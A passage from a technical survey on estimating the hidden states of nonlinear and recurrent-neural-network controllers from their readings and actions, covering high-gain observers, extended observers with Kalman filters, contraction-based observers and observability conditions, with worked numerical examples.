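With f̂ = 0, the observer does not use f. It returns running estimates of the action and its derivatives, as it would for any smooth signal. In the two-state controller, the second estimate also estimates the hidden state z₂, but only because dz₁/dt = z₂ and a = z₁.

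Suppose the first equation were

dz₁/dt = s − z₁ + z₂³

instead. If the action is 2, its derivative is 7 and the reading is 1, then z₂³ = 7 + 2 − 1 = 8 and z₂ = 2. If the last term were 2z₂, the same three numbers would give z₂ = 4. The observer supplies the 7 in both cases, and the outsider needs the equation to get from there to z₂. Without it, the pair (2, 7) still describes the controller's condition, in different coordinates from the ones the controller stores.

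Khalil and Praly state the general condition. Over a short enough window, the first few terms of a Taylor series describe the action well, and its coefficients are the action's derivatives. Differentiating a = g(z, s) repeatedly, and replacing dz/dt by f(z, s) each time, expresses these derivatives as functions of z, s and the derivatives of s. The controller is differentially observable of order m if, for a given s and its derivatives, no two values of z produce the same action and first m − 1 derivatives. Then there is a map Φ back to the state:

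z = Φ(a, da/dt, …, dᵐ⁻¹a/dtᵐ⁻¹; s, ds/dt, …, dᵐ⁻¹s/dtᵐ⁻¹).

This condition compares a state with all other states of interest, not just with its neighbours as Hermann and Krener's gradient test does. An outsider needs to know f and g to check the condition and to find Φ. Some controllers have states that cannot be determined from the usable derivatives, and a higher gain does not help to estimate those states.

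The map Φ can cause trouble even when it exists. It may involve derivatives of the readings, which the outsider must also estimate. It is defined only for derivatives that the controller can produce. If the first equation contained e^(z₂) in place of z₂³, da/dt + a − s would always be positive, but a noisy estimate of it could be negative, and no z₂ would fit. The designer has to extend Φ to such values in some reasonable way. Φ may also magnify errors. In the cubic example, the map takes a cube root, so when the true z₂ is zero, an error of 0.001 in the derivative becomes an error of 0.1 in z₂. Khalil and Praly point out that in such cases the estimate of z may converge more slowly than the estimates of the derivatives.

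### The triangular form and growth conditions

If the reading enters the controller's equations linearly, there is a form that avoids the derivatives of s. Teel and Praly (1994), in *Global stabilizability and observability imply semi-global stabilizability by output feedback*, take it from earlier work by Gauthier and Bornard. With ξ for the transformed state, it is

dξ₁/dt = ξ₂ + φ₁(ξ₁)s,

dξ₂/dt = ξ₃ + φ₂(ξ₁, ξ₂)s,

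…

dξₘ/dt = φ₀(ξ₁, …, ξₘ) + φₘ(ξ₁, …, ξₘ)s,

with a = ξ₁. The function that multiplies s in each equation depends only on that equation's own state and the ones before it. This lets the outsider work down the list. The action gives ξ₁, its rate of change together with s gives ξ₂, and so on, whatever the readings happen to be. By contrast, in the earlier example a = sz, a reading of zero hides the state.

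The observer for this form copies the equations and adds a correction (αᵢ/εⁱ)(a − ξ̂₁) to the ith one. In the rescaled equations, an error in ξⱼ that enters the ith equation through one of these functions is multiplied by ε^(1+i−j). The triangular shape ensures that j ≤ i, so this factor vanishes as ε goes to zero. If ξ₃ appeared in the first equation, the factor would be 1/ε, and raising the gain would increase the error's effect.

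The functions must also not be too steep. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if |f(z, s) − f(ẑ, s)| ≤ L‖z − ẑ‖ for all z and ẑ, so an error in the state causes an error in f at most L times as large. If the observer has an exact copy of such an f, δ shrinks along with the estimation error, and without noise both go to zero when ε is small enough for the given L. In the two-state controller with α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 2, a constant δ causes an error of 1.5εδ in z₂, and a sinusoidal δ of the same amplitude causes no larger an error at any frequency. If f depends only on z₂ and the reading, the feedback between the error and δ therefore dies out when 1.5εL < 1.

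The function sin z₂ has L = 1 everywhere, but z₂³ has no such constant because its slope, 3z₂², grows without limit. If the outsider knows that z₂ stays between −2 and 2, the slope is at most 12, and any ε below about 0.056 works as long as the observer clips ẑ₂ to the same range. If the outsider knows only that f is bounded, the observer can use a constant for f̂, but the error then becomes small and generally does not reach zero.

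### How the theory developed

Khalil and Praly trace high-gain observers to Doyle and Stein's 1979 work on linear control. Two papers from 1992 started separate lines of research on nonlinear systems.

In *A simple observer for nonlinear systems applications to bioreactors*, Gauthier, Hammouri and Othman (1992) constructed an observer for nonlinear systems that are observable for any input, assuming that certain functions were globally Lipschitz, and tried it on a biological process. This line of research focused on estimation itself, so its results apply directly to someone who only watches a controller.

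Also in 1992, Esfandiari and Khalil studied feedback loops driven by the estimates, without the global growth condition. According to Khalil and Praly, this work showed that peaking can combine with a nonlinearity to send the state to infinity in finite time. Suppose the cart's second equation were dx₂/dt = x₂³ + a. If a peak in the action left the cart with a velocity of 2 and the action then returned to zero, the velocity would become infinite after an eighth of a unit of time. To prevent this, Esfandiari and Khalil proposed limiting the action so that it saturates during the peak.

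Their proof still required that feedback could make the plant behave like a linear one. Teel and Praly removed this requirement. They assumed only that some smooth feedback from the full state stabilises the plant, and that the state is a smooth function of finitely many derivatives of the plant's output and input, for any input. Their controller generates the action by passing a signal through a chain of integrators, so the action's derivatives are available exactly and only the output's derivatives have to be estimated. They call these estimates "dirty derivatives". A higher gain makes them more accurate. They clip the resulting state estimate to the largest value that the true state can reach. For any bounded set of starting states, however large, there is a controller of this kind that brings the plant to rest from all of them. Teel and Praly wrote that the practical interest of the result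 was unclear because of the high gain.

This is called semi-global stabilisation, and in general no stronger guarantee is possible. *Global stabilization by output feedback* (Mazenc, Praly and Dayawansa, 1994) gives examples of observable plants that full-state feedback can stabilise globally, but that no controller with access only to the output can stabilise from every starting state. One example is the cart with dx₂/dt = x₂³ + a. If its velocity starts at 2 and the action is zero, the cart travels only 0.5 before its velocity becomes infinite. The position sensor therefore registers only a small change, and from a high enough starting velocity, the velocity becomes infinite before any given controller can react. Andrieu and Praly (2009) note that output feedback can stabilise this plant once the designer knows a bounded set that contains the starting state.

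Atassi and Khalil (1999), in *A separation principle for the stabilization of a class of nonlinear systems*, extended the result from stability to performance. A separation principle allows an engineer to design the feedback as if the whole state were measured, design the observer independently, and then connect the two. It holds for linear systems but can fail for nonlinear ones, even when the estimate converges exponentially. Andrieu and Praly repeat an example due to Kokotović:

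dx₁/dt = −x₁ + (a − x₂)x₁²,  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁²,  s = x₁.

The action a = x₂ cancels the troublesome term and leaves dx₁/dt = −x₁, which is stable. The controller cannot measure x₂, but it can estimate x₂ by running a copy of the second equation on the readings, and the estimate's error decays as e^(−t). But if x₁ starts at 3 and the estimate of x₂ starts too large by 1, x₁ becomes infinite after 0.55 units of time, well before the error has decayed.

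Atassi and Khalil showed that a fast enough high-gain observer avoids this for a class of nonlinear systems, provided the feedback is bounded. The observer then recovers the stability of the original design, the set of starting states from which it works, and its trajectories. The peak ends before the state has moved far, and afterwards the estimate is so accurate that the controller acts almost as it would with full measurement. Khalil and Praly stress that even the usual separation principle for linear systems does not guarantee the recovery of trajectories, as the cart example shows.

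### Remedies for noise and peaking

Because peaking happens at the start but noise matters throughout, one remedy is to change the gain as the observer runs. A small ε at first removes the starting error quickly, and a larger one later lets in less noise. Ahrens and Khalil, in *High-Gain Observers in the Presence of Measurement Noise*, switch between two gains. Sanfelice and Praly (2011) explain that the switch depends on the difference between the measured and predicted outputs, and that the method requires a known bound on the system's functions. Prasov and Khalil (2013), in *A Nonlinear High-Gain Observer for Systems With Measurement Noise*, instead make the correction a nonlinear function of this difference.

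How well such schemes work depends on what the designer knows beforehand. According to Khalil and Praly, a designer with no bound on either the noise or the steepness of f can only let ε decrease, and they see no practical solution. With a bound on the noise alone, the observer can lower ε when the output error is above a threshold and raise it otherwise. This can lead to bursting, in which ε becomes too large and the estimate is temporarily unstable. With both bounds, ε can move safely between a lower limit set by the noise and an upper limit set by f.

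A different remedy changes the observer's structure. *A High-Gain Nonlinear Observer with Limited Gain Power* (2015) describes an observer for m states that has 2m − 2 internal variables instead of m, and in which no gain grows faster than 1/ε². For four states and ε = 0.01, the largest gain is then of the order of 10⁴ instead of 10⁸. This "low-power" observer also rejects high-frequency noise better, at least for linear systems and in a simulated nonlinear oscillator, but it still peaks. *Low-power peaking-free high-gain observers* (Astolfi, Marconi and colleagues, 2018) presents a version without peaking. Neither design lowers the power of the gain for the two-state controller, because the standard observer's largest gain already grows only as 1/ε². *On the use of low-pass filters in high-gain observers* keeps the gains unchanged and filters the measurement, which reduces the effect of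 fast noise on the estimate.

Sliding-mode differentiators replace the linear correction with a discontinuous one. Livne and Levant (2014) describe a family of them that estimates n derivatives of a signal. Without noise, the estimates become exact after a finite time, whereas those of the high-gain observer with f̂ = 0 generally do not. The designer needs a bound on the derivative of order n + 1.

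*Deterministically Optimal Robust Exact Differentiators of Arbitrary Order* (2026) proves that differentiators with the smallest possible worst-case error exist for every order. It also proves that achieving this error at a given noise level requires the designer to know the ratio of the noise amplitude to the bound on the signal's highest derivative. For f̂ = 0, the formula ε = √(c₂μ/c₁) depends on the same ratio, since c₁ is then proportional to the bound on the action's second derivative. An outsider can often find the noise amplitude by testing the recording equipment, but without the controller's equations, they have to guess the derivative bound from past actions, which may not include the fastest changes the controller can produce.

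## A nonlinear control loop with states the output's derivatives do not show

In the two-state controller of the previous section, the action and its rate of change made up the whole hidden state. Many nonlinear systems also have states that the output and its derivatives do not show. A high-gain observer does not estimate these states by itself, but it can supply the signal that a second observer needs to estimate them.

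### The normal form

For a controller with one reading and one action, a change of coordinates often separates the two kinds of state:

dξ₁/dt = ξ₂, …, dξₘ₋₁/dt = ξₘ,

dξₘ/dt = b(q, ξ) + c(ξ, s),

dq/dt = φ(q, ξ),  a = ξ₁.

Engineers call this the normal form. The chain ξ consists of the action and its first m − 1 derivatives, and the remainder q is the state of the internal dynamics. Khalil and Praly note that the change of coordinates exists only under certain geometric and smoothness conditions.

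The relative degree m is how many times one must differentiate the output before the input appears. The PI controller has relative degree zero, because its reading enters the action directly. The two-state controller has relative degree two, equal to its number of states, so it has no remainder.

If the output stays at zero, all of ξ is zero and the remaining state q follows the zero dynamics, dq/dt = φ(q, 0). A system is minimum phase if its zero dynamics have an asymptotically stable equilibrium. The zero dynamics are the nonlinear counterpart of the zeros, which in the linear case determined whether an attacker could estimate a controller's state from its actions alone.

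### A chain of two and a remainder of one

Boker (2013), in *Estimation and Control of Nonlinear Systems Using Extended High-Gain Observers*, gives a small example. Written as a controller, it is

dz₁/dt = z₂,

dz₂/dt = h(z₁, z₂, z₃) + s,

dz₃/dt = z₁ + z₂ − z₃,  a = z₁.

The reading first appears in the second derivative of the action, so the relative degree is two, and z₃ is the state that the action and its first derivative do not show. When the action is held at zero, dz₃/dt = −z₃, so z₃ decays to zero and the controller is minimum phase.

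The two-state high-gain observer recovers z₁ and z₂ even if the outsider has no model of h, but it has no equation for z₃. Two such controllers can have the same action and the same rate of change of that action at a given moment, even if z₃ is 0 in one and 5 in the other.

### Running a copy of the remainder

The outsider can estimate z₃ by simulating its equation with the observer's estimates as inputs:

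dẑ₃/dt = ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ − ẑ₃.

If we ignore the small errors in ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, the error in ẑ₃ shrinks as e^(−t), so a starting error of 5 falls to about 0.25 after three units of time. If the last term of the controller's equation were +z₃ instead, the same error would grow to about 100 over the same time. Boker writes that earlier high-gain observers for the full state were limited to minimum-phase systems.

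Minimum phase does not guarantee that a copy's error shrinks, though, because it only concerns the dynamics while the output is zero. If the remainder follows dq/dt = (a − 1)q, where a is the action, the zero dynamics are dq/dt = −q, which is stable. But while the action stays at 2, the copy's error grows as e^t.

A copy's error can also shrink when the plant is not minimum phase. *Semi-global Output Feedback Stabilization of Non-Minimum Phase Nonlinear Systems* (Boker and Khalil, 2016) uses a plant whose output is the reading s and whose remaining state q follows dq/dt = s + q cos s. At s = 0, q grows as e^t, so the plant is not minimum phase. If s stayed at 3, however, cos s would be about −0.99 and the copy's error would shrink. For a copy to converge, the dynamics of q must be contracting along the outputs that actually occur.

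### The extra signal

In the three-state controller, the second derivative of the action equals h(z₁, z₂, z₃) + s. The outsider knows s, so one more derivative reveals the value of h, which depends on z₃. Call this value σ. An extended high-gain observer treats σ as an additional state:

dẑ₁/dt = ẑ₂ + (α₁/ε)(a − ẑ₁),

dẑ₂/dt = σ̂ + s + (α₂/ε²)(a − ẑ₁),

dσ̂/dt = (α₃/ε³)(a − ẑ₁).

If h = z₃ − z₁, then σ̂ + ẑ₁ estimates z₃, whether z₃ decays or grows by itself. Boker similarly notes that, for a voltage converter with a single hidden number, dividing σ̂ by a known factor is enough to estimate that number.

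If the remainder contains several numbers, σ is only one combination of them. The outsider then needs a second observer, which treats σ̂ as its measurement:

dq̂/dt = φ(q̂, ξ̂) + L(σ̂ − b(q̂, ξ̂)).

If the remainder is linear, it has the form dq/dt = Fq plus terms in ξ, with σ = Hq. Once the first observer has converged, the error follows dq̃/dt = (F − LH)q̃, as in a Luenberger observer for the remainder alone. Boker notes that the pair (F, H) is observable exactly when the whole linear system is. When it is, the outsider can choose L to set how fast the error decays, even if F is unstable.

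The second observer uses σ̂ as if it were a real measurement, so the first observer needs to converge before q̂ has moved far. A small ε makes it converge that quickly. The designer also clips σ̂ and ξ̂ to the range of the true signals so that peaking does not disrupt the second observer.

### Boker and Khalil's pairing

Boker and Khalil (2013), in *Nonlinear observers comprising high-gain observers and extended Kalman filters*, use an extended Kalman filter as the second observer. This is a Kalman filter for nonlinear equations, which it linearises around the current estimate. Let F now stand for ∂φ/∂q and H for ∂b/∂q, both evaluated at that estimate. The filter computes its gain from

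dP/dt = FP + PFᵀ + Q − PHᵀR⁻¹HP,  L = PHᵀR⁻¹.

Here Q and R are positive definite matrices that the designer picks to tune the filter, and they need not describe any real noise.

Boker's doctoral thesis gives the conditions for convergence. The designer must know φ, b and c, which must be smooth. The system's trajectories must stay within known bounded sets. H and P must stay bounded, and P must also stay away from zero. According to the thesis, P behaves this way if the remainder, with σ as its output, is observable for every input or has a uniform form of detectability. The thesis notes, however, that some common ways of establishing the condition are hard to check in advance.

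Under these conditions, and without noise, the error goes to zero exponentially if ε is small enough. The chain's estimates can start anywhere in a bounded set, but q̂ has to start near the true q because the filter relies on linearisation. If φ and b are linear in q, the starting error in q̂ can lie in any bounded set, however large. The conditions do not require the zero dynamics to be stable.

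One of their examples is a synchronous generator connected to a large power grid. The outsider measures a voltage, knows the field voltage that drives the machine, and wants to estimate the rotor's angle and speed. The relative degree is one, so the chain contains only the measured voltage. Here σ is about 0.26 times the cosine of the angle. In the simulation, the angle starts at 1 radian and its estimate at 0, and Boker reports that the estimates of angle and speed both converge fairly quickly.

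The generator is not minimum phase. If the measured voltage stays at zero, the rotor eventually turns at a constant speed, and the error in a plain copy's angle would never disappear. But the simulation does not run at zero voltage. With the stated parameters, the machine has a steady state at a voltage of about 2.5 and an angle of about 0.17 radians, and near that point small errors in a plain copy decay as e^(−2t) as well. So the simulation shows that the pairing works, but not that it was necessary.

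In the other example, which is a better test, a platform slides on a spring without friction and carries a rotating weight. The only sensor measures the weight's angle. The remainder is two numbers that, together with the weight's motion, give the platform's position and velocity. An error in a copy of this remainder would oscillate about 1.8 times per second and never shrink. Boker's observer starts with all its estimates at zero and soon tracks the platform. It can handle a large starting error because the equations are linear in the remainder. Here σ contains the cosine of the weight's angle as a factor, so it carries no information about the platform when the weight's arm points along the platform's direction of travel. The filter recomputes its gain continuously and reduces the correction at such moments.

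### Seeing only the sensor side

In these examples the outsider sees both the system's input and its output. An outsider who sees only the readings s must treat the whole loop as one system with s as its output. The unseen states are then the plant's unmeasured states and the controller's entire memory.

With F now standing for the plant's equations, the nonlinear loop that Chong studies is

dx/dt = F(x, a),  s = h(x),

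dz/dt = f(z, s),  a = g(z, s).

The outsider knows all four functions exactly but not the actions or the starting values of x and z. Chong also assumes that the loop settles at an equilibrium and leaves out noise.

Chong calls the loop detectable if some observer recovers x and z from the readings. The observer runs the equations of both plant and controller with a correction that depends on s − ŝ, and its error must go to zero from every starting point. It then follows almost directly that passive observation is enough to estimate the controller's state. The hard part is finding the correction, for which Chong refers to methods for particular classes of systems. If the loop is not detectable, the paper's method requires active excitation of the loop.

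Boker and Khalil's plant from 2016 shows why the outsider needs both sets of equations. The plant is

dq/dt = s + q cos s,  ds/dt = s² + q + a,

and its controller computes

a = −4q̂ − 3s − s² − 2q̂ cos s,

where q̂ comes from an observer pair inside the controller. An outsider who wants the controller's state therefore wants, among other things, the controller's own estimate of q. Substituting the action into the plant's equation gives

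ds/dt + 3s = q − (4 + 2 cos s)q̂.

The readings and their derivative give the left-hand side, but the right-hand side has two unknowns. If the controller's estimate happens to be accurate, so that q̂ = q, the outsider can solve for it:

q̂ = −(ds/dt + 3s)/(3 + 2 cos s).

Otherwise, the outsider has to use the equations for both q and q̂ to separate them over time. A copy of the controller alone would not work, because with the paper's gains and near s = 0, an error in the copy eventually grows roughly as e^(10.6t).

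Chong's setting has no noise, so no new disturbance enters the plant and an outsider can predict its motion exactly. This makes it possible to estimate the state of an unstable controller perfectly, which an attacker could not do in the linear problem with noise.

Eventual convergence is also a weak requirement for a loop that settles at a known equilibrium, because an outsider could meet it by ignoring the readings and always guessing the equilibrium values. The observer is useful if it converges before the loop settles, but Chong's definition of detectability sets no minimum speed of convergence.

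### Errors in the model of the unseen part

A high-gain observer tolerates a poor model of the chain's last equation, but not a poor model of the remainder. Suppose the three-state controller's action has been 1 for a long time, so that z₃ = 1. If the outsider believes that z₃ decays at rate 0.8 instead of 1, the outsider's copy settles at 1.25, which is 25 per cent too high for every ε.

A second observer reduces this error. With h = z₃ − z₁, as before, and a correction gain of L = 9, the estimate settles at about 1.02. But the estimate now also depends on the model of h. If the real h includes an extra constant of 0.2, the outsider attributes it to z₃, and the estimate settles at 1.18 even with the correct decay rate. A higher L moves it closer to 1.2.

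Boker mentions that engineers also use extended high-gain observers to estimate disturbances and modelling errors, which the controller then cancels. The observer is the same in both uses, so an outsider can tell only from the model of h whether a change in σ̂ comes from a hidden state or from a disturbance. When the observer is paired with a Kalman filter, such errors reach the filter as measurement noise, and Boker leaves open how well the filter then performs.

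The requirement is less strict for some systems. Boker also treats a robot arm whose motor turns a link through a flexible joint, with a sensor only on the motor. The extra signal σ is the link's angle multiplied by the joint's stiffness and divided by the motor's inertia, so its derivative gives the link's velocity. The hidden part forms a chain of its own, so a second high-gain observer can estimate it, as long as the first observer is even faster. The load's mass appears only in the last equation of this second chain, where a higher gain suppresses the effect of a wrong value. Boker's simulations support this, but the thesis gives no proof.

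The outsider still needs to know the joint's stiffness accurately. The joint's torque equals its stiffness times its twist, which is the difference between the link's angle and the motor's. If the assumed stiffness is 10 per cent too high, the estimate of the link's angle is wrong by about 9 per cent of the twist, whatever the gain. Noise is also a problem, because the link's velocity now comes from the third derivative of the measured angle.

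An outsider who sees only the readings must model even more of the system correctly. In the PI loop, the plant model implied z = 6. If an unmodelled constant load supplies a third of the action the model requires, the true z is 4, but the observer still settles at 6. Its predicted readings match the real ones exactly, so the correction is zero and the error cannot be detected from the readings.

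## A recurrent network controller with known weights

An outsider who has a network controller's weights does not have to worry about modelling errors on the controller's side. The network is a program, and its weights and architecture are its equations. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, train recurrent networks to control plants whose sensors measure only part of the plant's state, which is why the controller needs a memory. With w now standing for the outputs of the network's units, their controller is

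z(k+1) = Az(k) + B₁w(k) + B₂s(k),

a(k) = C₁z(k) + D₁w(k) + D₂s(k),

w(k) = φ(C₂z(k) + D₃s(k)).

Training sets all the matrices. The activation function φ applies a fixed nonlinear curve to each unit's input. A common choice is tanh, which has a slope of 1 at zero and levels off at −1 and 1. If B₁ and D₁ are zero, the units have no effect, and the controller is the linear kind that Umsonst and Sandberg studied. The hidden state starts at zero.

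### Running a copy from a known start

Suppose the outsider has recorded every reading since the start and the network has no random component. The outsider sets ẑ(0) = 0, computes w(0) from ẑ(0) and s(0), computes ẑ(1) from those, and so on. For example, in a one-unit network with z(k+1) = tanh(0.6z(k) + s(k)), readings of 1, 0 and −0.5 move the memory from 0 to 0.76, 0.43 and then −0.24, and the copy goes through the same values.

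Here the outsider doesn't need an observer or the actions. The copy also contains the parts of the memory that never affect an action, which no observer could recover from the signals.

Either the two programs must also round numbers in the same way, or the network must not magnify small differences. If it doubled them at every step, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ would grow to 1 after about 53 steps.

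### An unknown start

An outsider who begins watching later has to guess the hidden state, but the error in that guess shrinks toward zero if the network is contracting. In discrete time, a network is contracting if there is a factor ρ < 1 such that, whenever two copies receive the same reading, the distance between their hidden states after the step is at most ρ times the distance before it. The one-unit network above has this property with ρ = 0.6, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. After ten steps, the error is therefore at most about 0.6 per cent of its starting size, whatever the readings are.

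With many units, one has to test for contraction. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, give such tests for several kinds of recurrent network, including

dz/dt = −z + Ψ(Wz + Bs),

where Ψ applies an activation function with a slope between 0 and 1 to each unit. The network is contracting at rate c if there are a positive definite matrix P and a positive diagonal matrix Q such that

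[−2(1−c)P, P + WᵀQ; P + QW, −2Q] ⪯ 0,

meaning that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. For a single unit with a positive weight W, the best rate this gives is c = 1 − W, so a weight of 0.6 makes the error shrink at least as fast as e^(−0.4t). The same formula holds for any symmetric W whose largest eigenvalue is between 0 and 1, with that eigenvalue in place of the weight.

For other weight matrices, the eigenvalues of W − I may not be enough to show that the network contracts. If W = [0 4; −4 0] connects two units, the eigenvalues are −1 ± 4i, so a linear network with these weights would be stable. But Gokhale and colleagues show that the nonlinear network does not contract in any fixed weighted Euclidean norm.

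The test can miss some contracting networks, but it runs in polynomial time. A more exact test would have to check 2ⁿ matrix inequalities for n units, which is 256 for eight units and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

As with linear controllers, a guarantee that the whole control loop is stable does not ensure that a copy of the controller, fed the same readings, will converge to the true state. Gu and colleagues restrict training to weights for which a matrix inequality proves that plant and network together return to zero exponentially, but the network may still fail to contract by itself. For example, let the plant be x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.2a(k) with s = x, and let the controller be z(k+1) = tanh(1.2z(k) + s(k)) with a = z. From moderate starting values, x and z both go to zero. As the readings fade to zero, a copy that starts slightly wrong comes to follow ẑ(k+1) = tanh(1.2ẑ(k)) and settles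 near 0.66 or −0.66. The outsider would estimate z better by always guessing zero, since z itself goes to zero.

### A network that stores one bit

Consider the network

z(k+1) = tanh(2z(k) + s(k)).

When the reading is zero, any positive value of z moves to about 0.96 and any negative value to about −0.96, so the network stores one bit. A strong enough reading can change that bit. If z is 0.96, a reading of −3 changes it to tanh(1.92 − 3), or about −0.80, and z then settles near −0.96 once the reading returns to zero.

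A copy that starts on the correct side converges quickly, because the curve is almost flat near 0.96 and each step reduces a small error to about 17 per cent of its size. A copy that starts on the wrong side stays wrong by about 1.92 for as long as the readings remain small, even though the outsider has the exact weights and every reading. The outsider can learn which side is correct only from the action, because the event that set the bit happened before the outsider arrived.

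Copying therefore fails where a network has long-lasting memory. Suppose two networks with the same weights received different readings in the past but receive the same readings from now on. If the networks are contracting, their states converge, and the effect of the past readings fades at the same rate as the error from a copy's bad initial guess. An outsider who has watched for k steps lacks exactly the information that the network has retained from before those steps.

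Some networks store a continuous quantity in this way. *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems* (2019) describes a line attractor, which is a line of resting states. The network returns to the line from nearby but does not converge or diverge along it. Such a network integrates its inputs perfectly, like the PI controller, and a copy's error along the line is permanent. If the weights are slightly off, the memory fades slowly, and so does the copy's error. If the error is multiplied by 0.999 at each step, 37 per cent of it is left after a thousand steps. The paper adds a term to the training objective that pushes part of the network towards a line attractor, because this helps with tasks that require long memory. Training can therefore deliberately produce the property that makes a copy's error persist.

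### Correcting the copy with the action

If the action is a = Cz, the outsider can compare it with the copy's prediction and feed the difference back. Gokhale and colleagues put the correction inside the activation function:

dẑ/dt = −ẑ + Ψ(Wẑ + Bs + L(a − Cẑ)).

The observer is then itself a recurrent network, with weights W − LC in place of W. The designer looks for a gain L that makes this second network contracting. The true z also satisfies the observer's equation, because the correction vanishes when ẑ = z, so contraction makes ẑ converge to z from any start. Substituting W − LC into the earlier test and writing M for QL gives

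[−2(1−c)P, P + WᵀQ − CᵀMᵀ; P + QW − MC, −2Q] ⪯ 0.

For a chosen rate c, the condition is a linear matrix inequality in the unknowns P, Q and M. Standard software can solve it or report that it has no solution. If a solution exists, the gain is L = Q⁻¹M.

For the one-bit network with a = z and L = 1.5, the same kind of observer in discrete time is ẑ(k+1) = tanh(0.5ẑ(k) + s(k) + 1.5a(k)). Its error at least halves at every step. If the true bit is 0.96 and the estimate starts at −0.96, the next two estimates are 0.74 and 0.95. In this example the outsider could have read the bit directly from the action, since a = z.

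Gokhale and colleagues prove that such a gain can exist only if the pair (W − I, C) is detectable in the linear sense. Their certificate must cover every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity, which makes the network linear with matrix W − I. In that case, the condition is the same as for a Luenberger observer. But detectability is not sufficient, because the certificate must also cover activation functions that flatten out.

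They test the method on a standard model of two connected tanks. They first fit a network of eight tanh units to the tanks and then design an observer, a feedback law and a slow integral controller for it. In simulation, the output follows a reference that changes in steps. This shows that the observer's estimates were good enough for control, but not how large their errors were.

Their design does not rely on large gains, and they present it as a way to avoid the peaking and noise sensitivity of high-gain observers. However, it requires the observer to contract from every starting error, which is a strong condition. Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025) relax this condition in *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*. They note that physical systems usually operate in a bounded region, and they design observers whose guarantees hold only in that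 region.

For example, let z(k+1) = 1.5z(k) − tanh(z(k)) + s(k). Each step multiplies the error of a copy with state ẑ by 1.5 minus the slope of tanh at some point between z and ẑ. Far from zero, that slope is almost zero, so the error grows by nearly half at each step. Within ±0.55 of zero, the slope is at least 0.75, so the error shrinks to at most 75 per cent of its previous value. An outsider who knows that the network and the copy both stay in this range can rely on the copy, even though the network is not contracting everywhere.

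Ravasio and colleagues build this trade-off into the inequalities. They choose a number h ≥ 1 for each unit. Setting h = 1 gives a condition valid everywhere. A larger h makes the inequality easier to satisfy but requires the unit's input to stay in a smaller interval, which for tanh is ±0.88 at h = 2 and ±0.55 at h = 4. The observer has two gains, one inside the activation function and one outside. The method also produces an ellipsoid that the error never leaves, even with bounded disturbances and measurement noise, provided the error starts inside it and the inputs to the units stay within their limits.

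The central inequality has a solution for some choice of the numbers h if and only if the network's linearisation at zero is detectable from the output. Whether the other inequalities also have solutions depends mainly on the size of the disturbances and the noise.

Their example is a simulated process in which a flow of alkaline solution controls the pH of a liquid. They fit a network with eight states and five tanh units to readings taken every 15 seconds, and they add measurement noise of up to ±0.01. A controller uses the observer's estimates to plan ten steps ahead, and it tracks changes in the pH setpoint. Both the flow and the pH stay within the bands that the theory gives around the planned course. These results again test the estimates indirectly.

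### From a network model of a plant to a network controller

In both papers, the observed network is a model of a plant, so its input is the action and its output is the sensor reading. A controller instead takes the sensor reading as input and outputs the action.

A controller's hidden state is in some ways easier to estimate than that of a physical process. The weights define the controller exactly, whereas a network fitted to tanks or a chemical process only approximates it. A deterministic controller also has no disturbance acting on its memory. With exact weights, no disturbance and no recording noise, the error of Ravasio and colleagues' observer goes to zero instead of just staying bounded.

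The controller of Gu and colleagues is harder to handle because its action can depend on the unit outputs w as well as on z. The outsider can subtract the known term D₂s, but D₁w depends on the unknown state, so a = Cz no longer holds and neither design applies unchanged. Larger networks are also harder, since the matrix P contains 36 independent numbers for eight states and 500,500 for a thousand. Ravasio and colleagues argue that networks made for control need not be very large, and they leave large-scale systems and deep recurrent networks to future work.

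Gokhale and colleagues' own control scheme gives one kind of network controller for which the outsider's problem is already solved. Its memory z is an estimate of the plant's state, and it follows

dz/dt = E(z, a, s),  a = K(z),

where E is a contracting observer of the plant and K is the feedback law. An outsider who sees both signals can run dẑ/dt = E(ẑ, a, s), using the recorded action instead of K(ẑ). The controller and the outsider's program are then two copies of a contracting system with the same inputs, so ẑ converges to z. An outsider who sees only the readings has to use K(ẑ). The designers never required the resulting system to be contracting, so this second copy may fail to converge.

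### Which memories affect the actions

Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, give an exact condition for observability. They study networks of the form

z(k+1) = σ(Az(k) + Bs(k)),  a(k) = Cz(k),

and a corresponding form in continuous time. Their theorem makes two assumptions. One is that every row of B is nonzero and that no two rows are equal or opposite, so the readings reach every unit, each with a different strength. The other is that the activation function has an "independence property". Take several curves σ(bᵢs + βᵢ) whose pairs (bᵢ, βᵢ) are all different, even after a change of sign, and whose bᵢ are nonzero. Then no weighted sum of them, with nonzero weights, is constant. The logistic function and tanh both have this property.

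Under these assumptions, the network is observable if and only if it meets two conditions. First, no group of units may be cut off from the action. A group is cut off if none of its units feeds the action or any unit outside the group. Second, no nonzero vector p may satisfy both Ap = 0 and Cp = 0, because adding such a p to the memory would change neither the present action nor the memory from the next step on.

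The proof uses the way the next action depends on the reading. With one reading and one action, the next action is the sum of the terms cᵢσ(bᵢs + βᵢ), where βᵢ is the ith component of Az. Trying every reading s from the same state would give a curve of next actions against s. By the independence property, that curve determines βᵢ for every unit that feeds the action. The other units affect these values at later steps through the connections, so the same argument extends to them.

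A network with two units shows how far this is from the linear case:

z₁(k+1) = tanh(2z₁(k) + s(k)),

z₂(k+1) = tanh(2z₂(k) + 2s(k)),

a(k) = z₁(k) − z₂(k).

Each unit stores one bit. Without tanh, the observability matrix would have the rows [1 −1] and [2 −2], so its rank would be 1. The actions would depend only on the difference between the two memories, and an error in their sum would double at every step. The linear version is therefore not detectable, so neither matrix-inequality design yields an observer for this network.

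With tanh, however, the network passes both tests. The matrix A = 2I is invertible, so Ap = 0 only for p = 0, and both units feed the action. The hard pair to tell apart is (0.96, 0.96) and (−0.96, −0.96), since both produce an action of zero. After a reading of 0.5, the action is −0.010 from the first state and −0.165 from the second. The actions differ because the reading pushes the two units by different amounts, and tanh is flatter where the units land from the first state than where they land from the second. An outsider can run one copy of the network from each state and discard the copy that predicts the wrong action. This is easy for two unknown bits, but 20 could require about a million copies.

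If all readings are zero, the two copies always produce the same outputs, so an outsider who only watches has to wait for a reading that makes their outputs differ.

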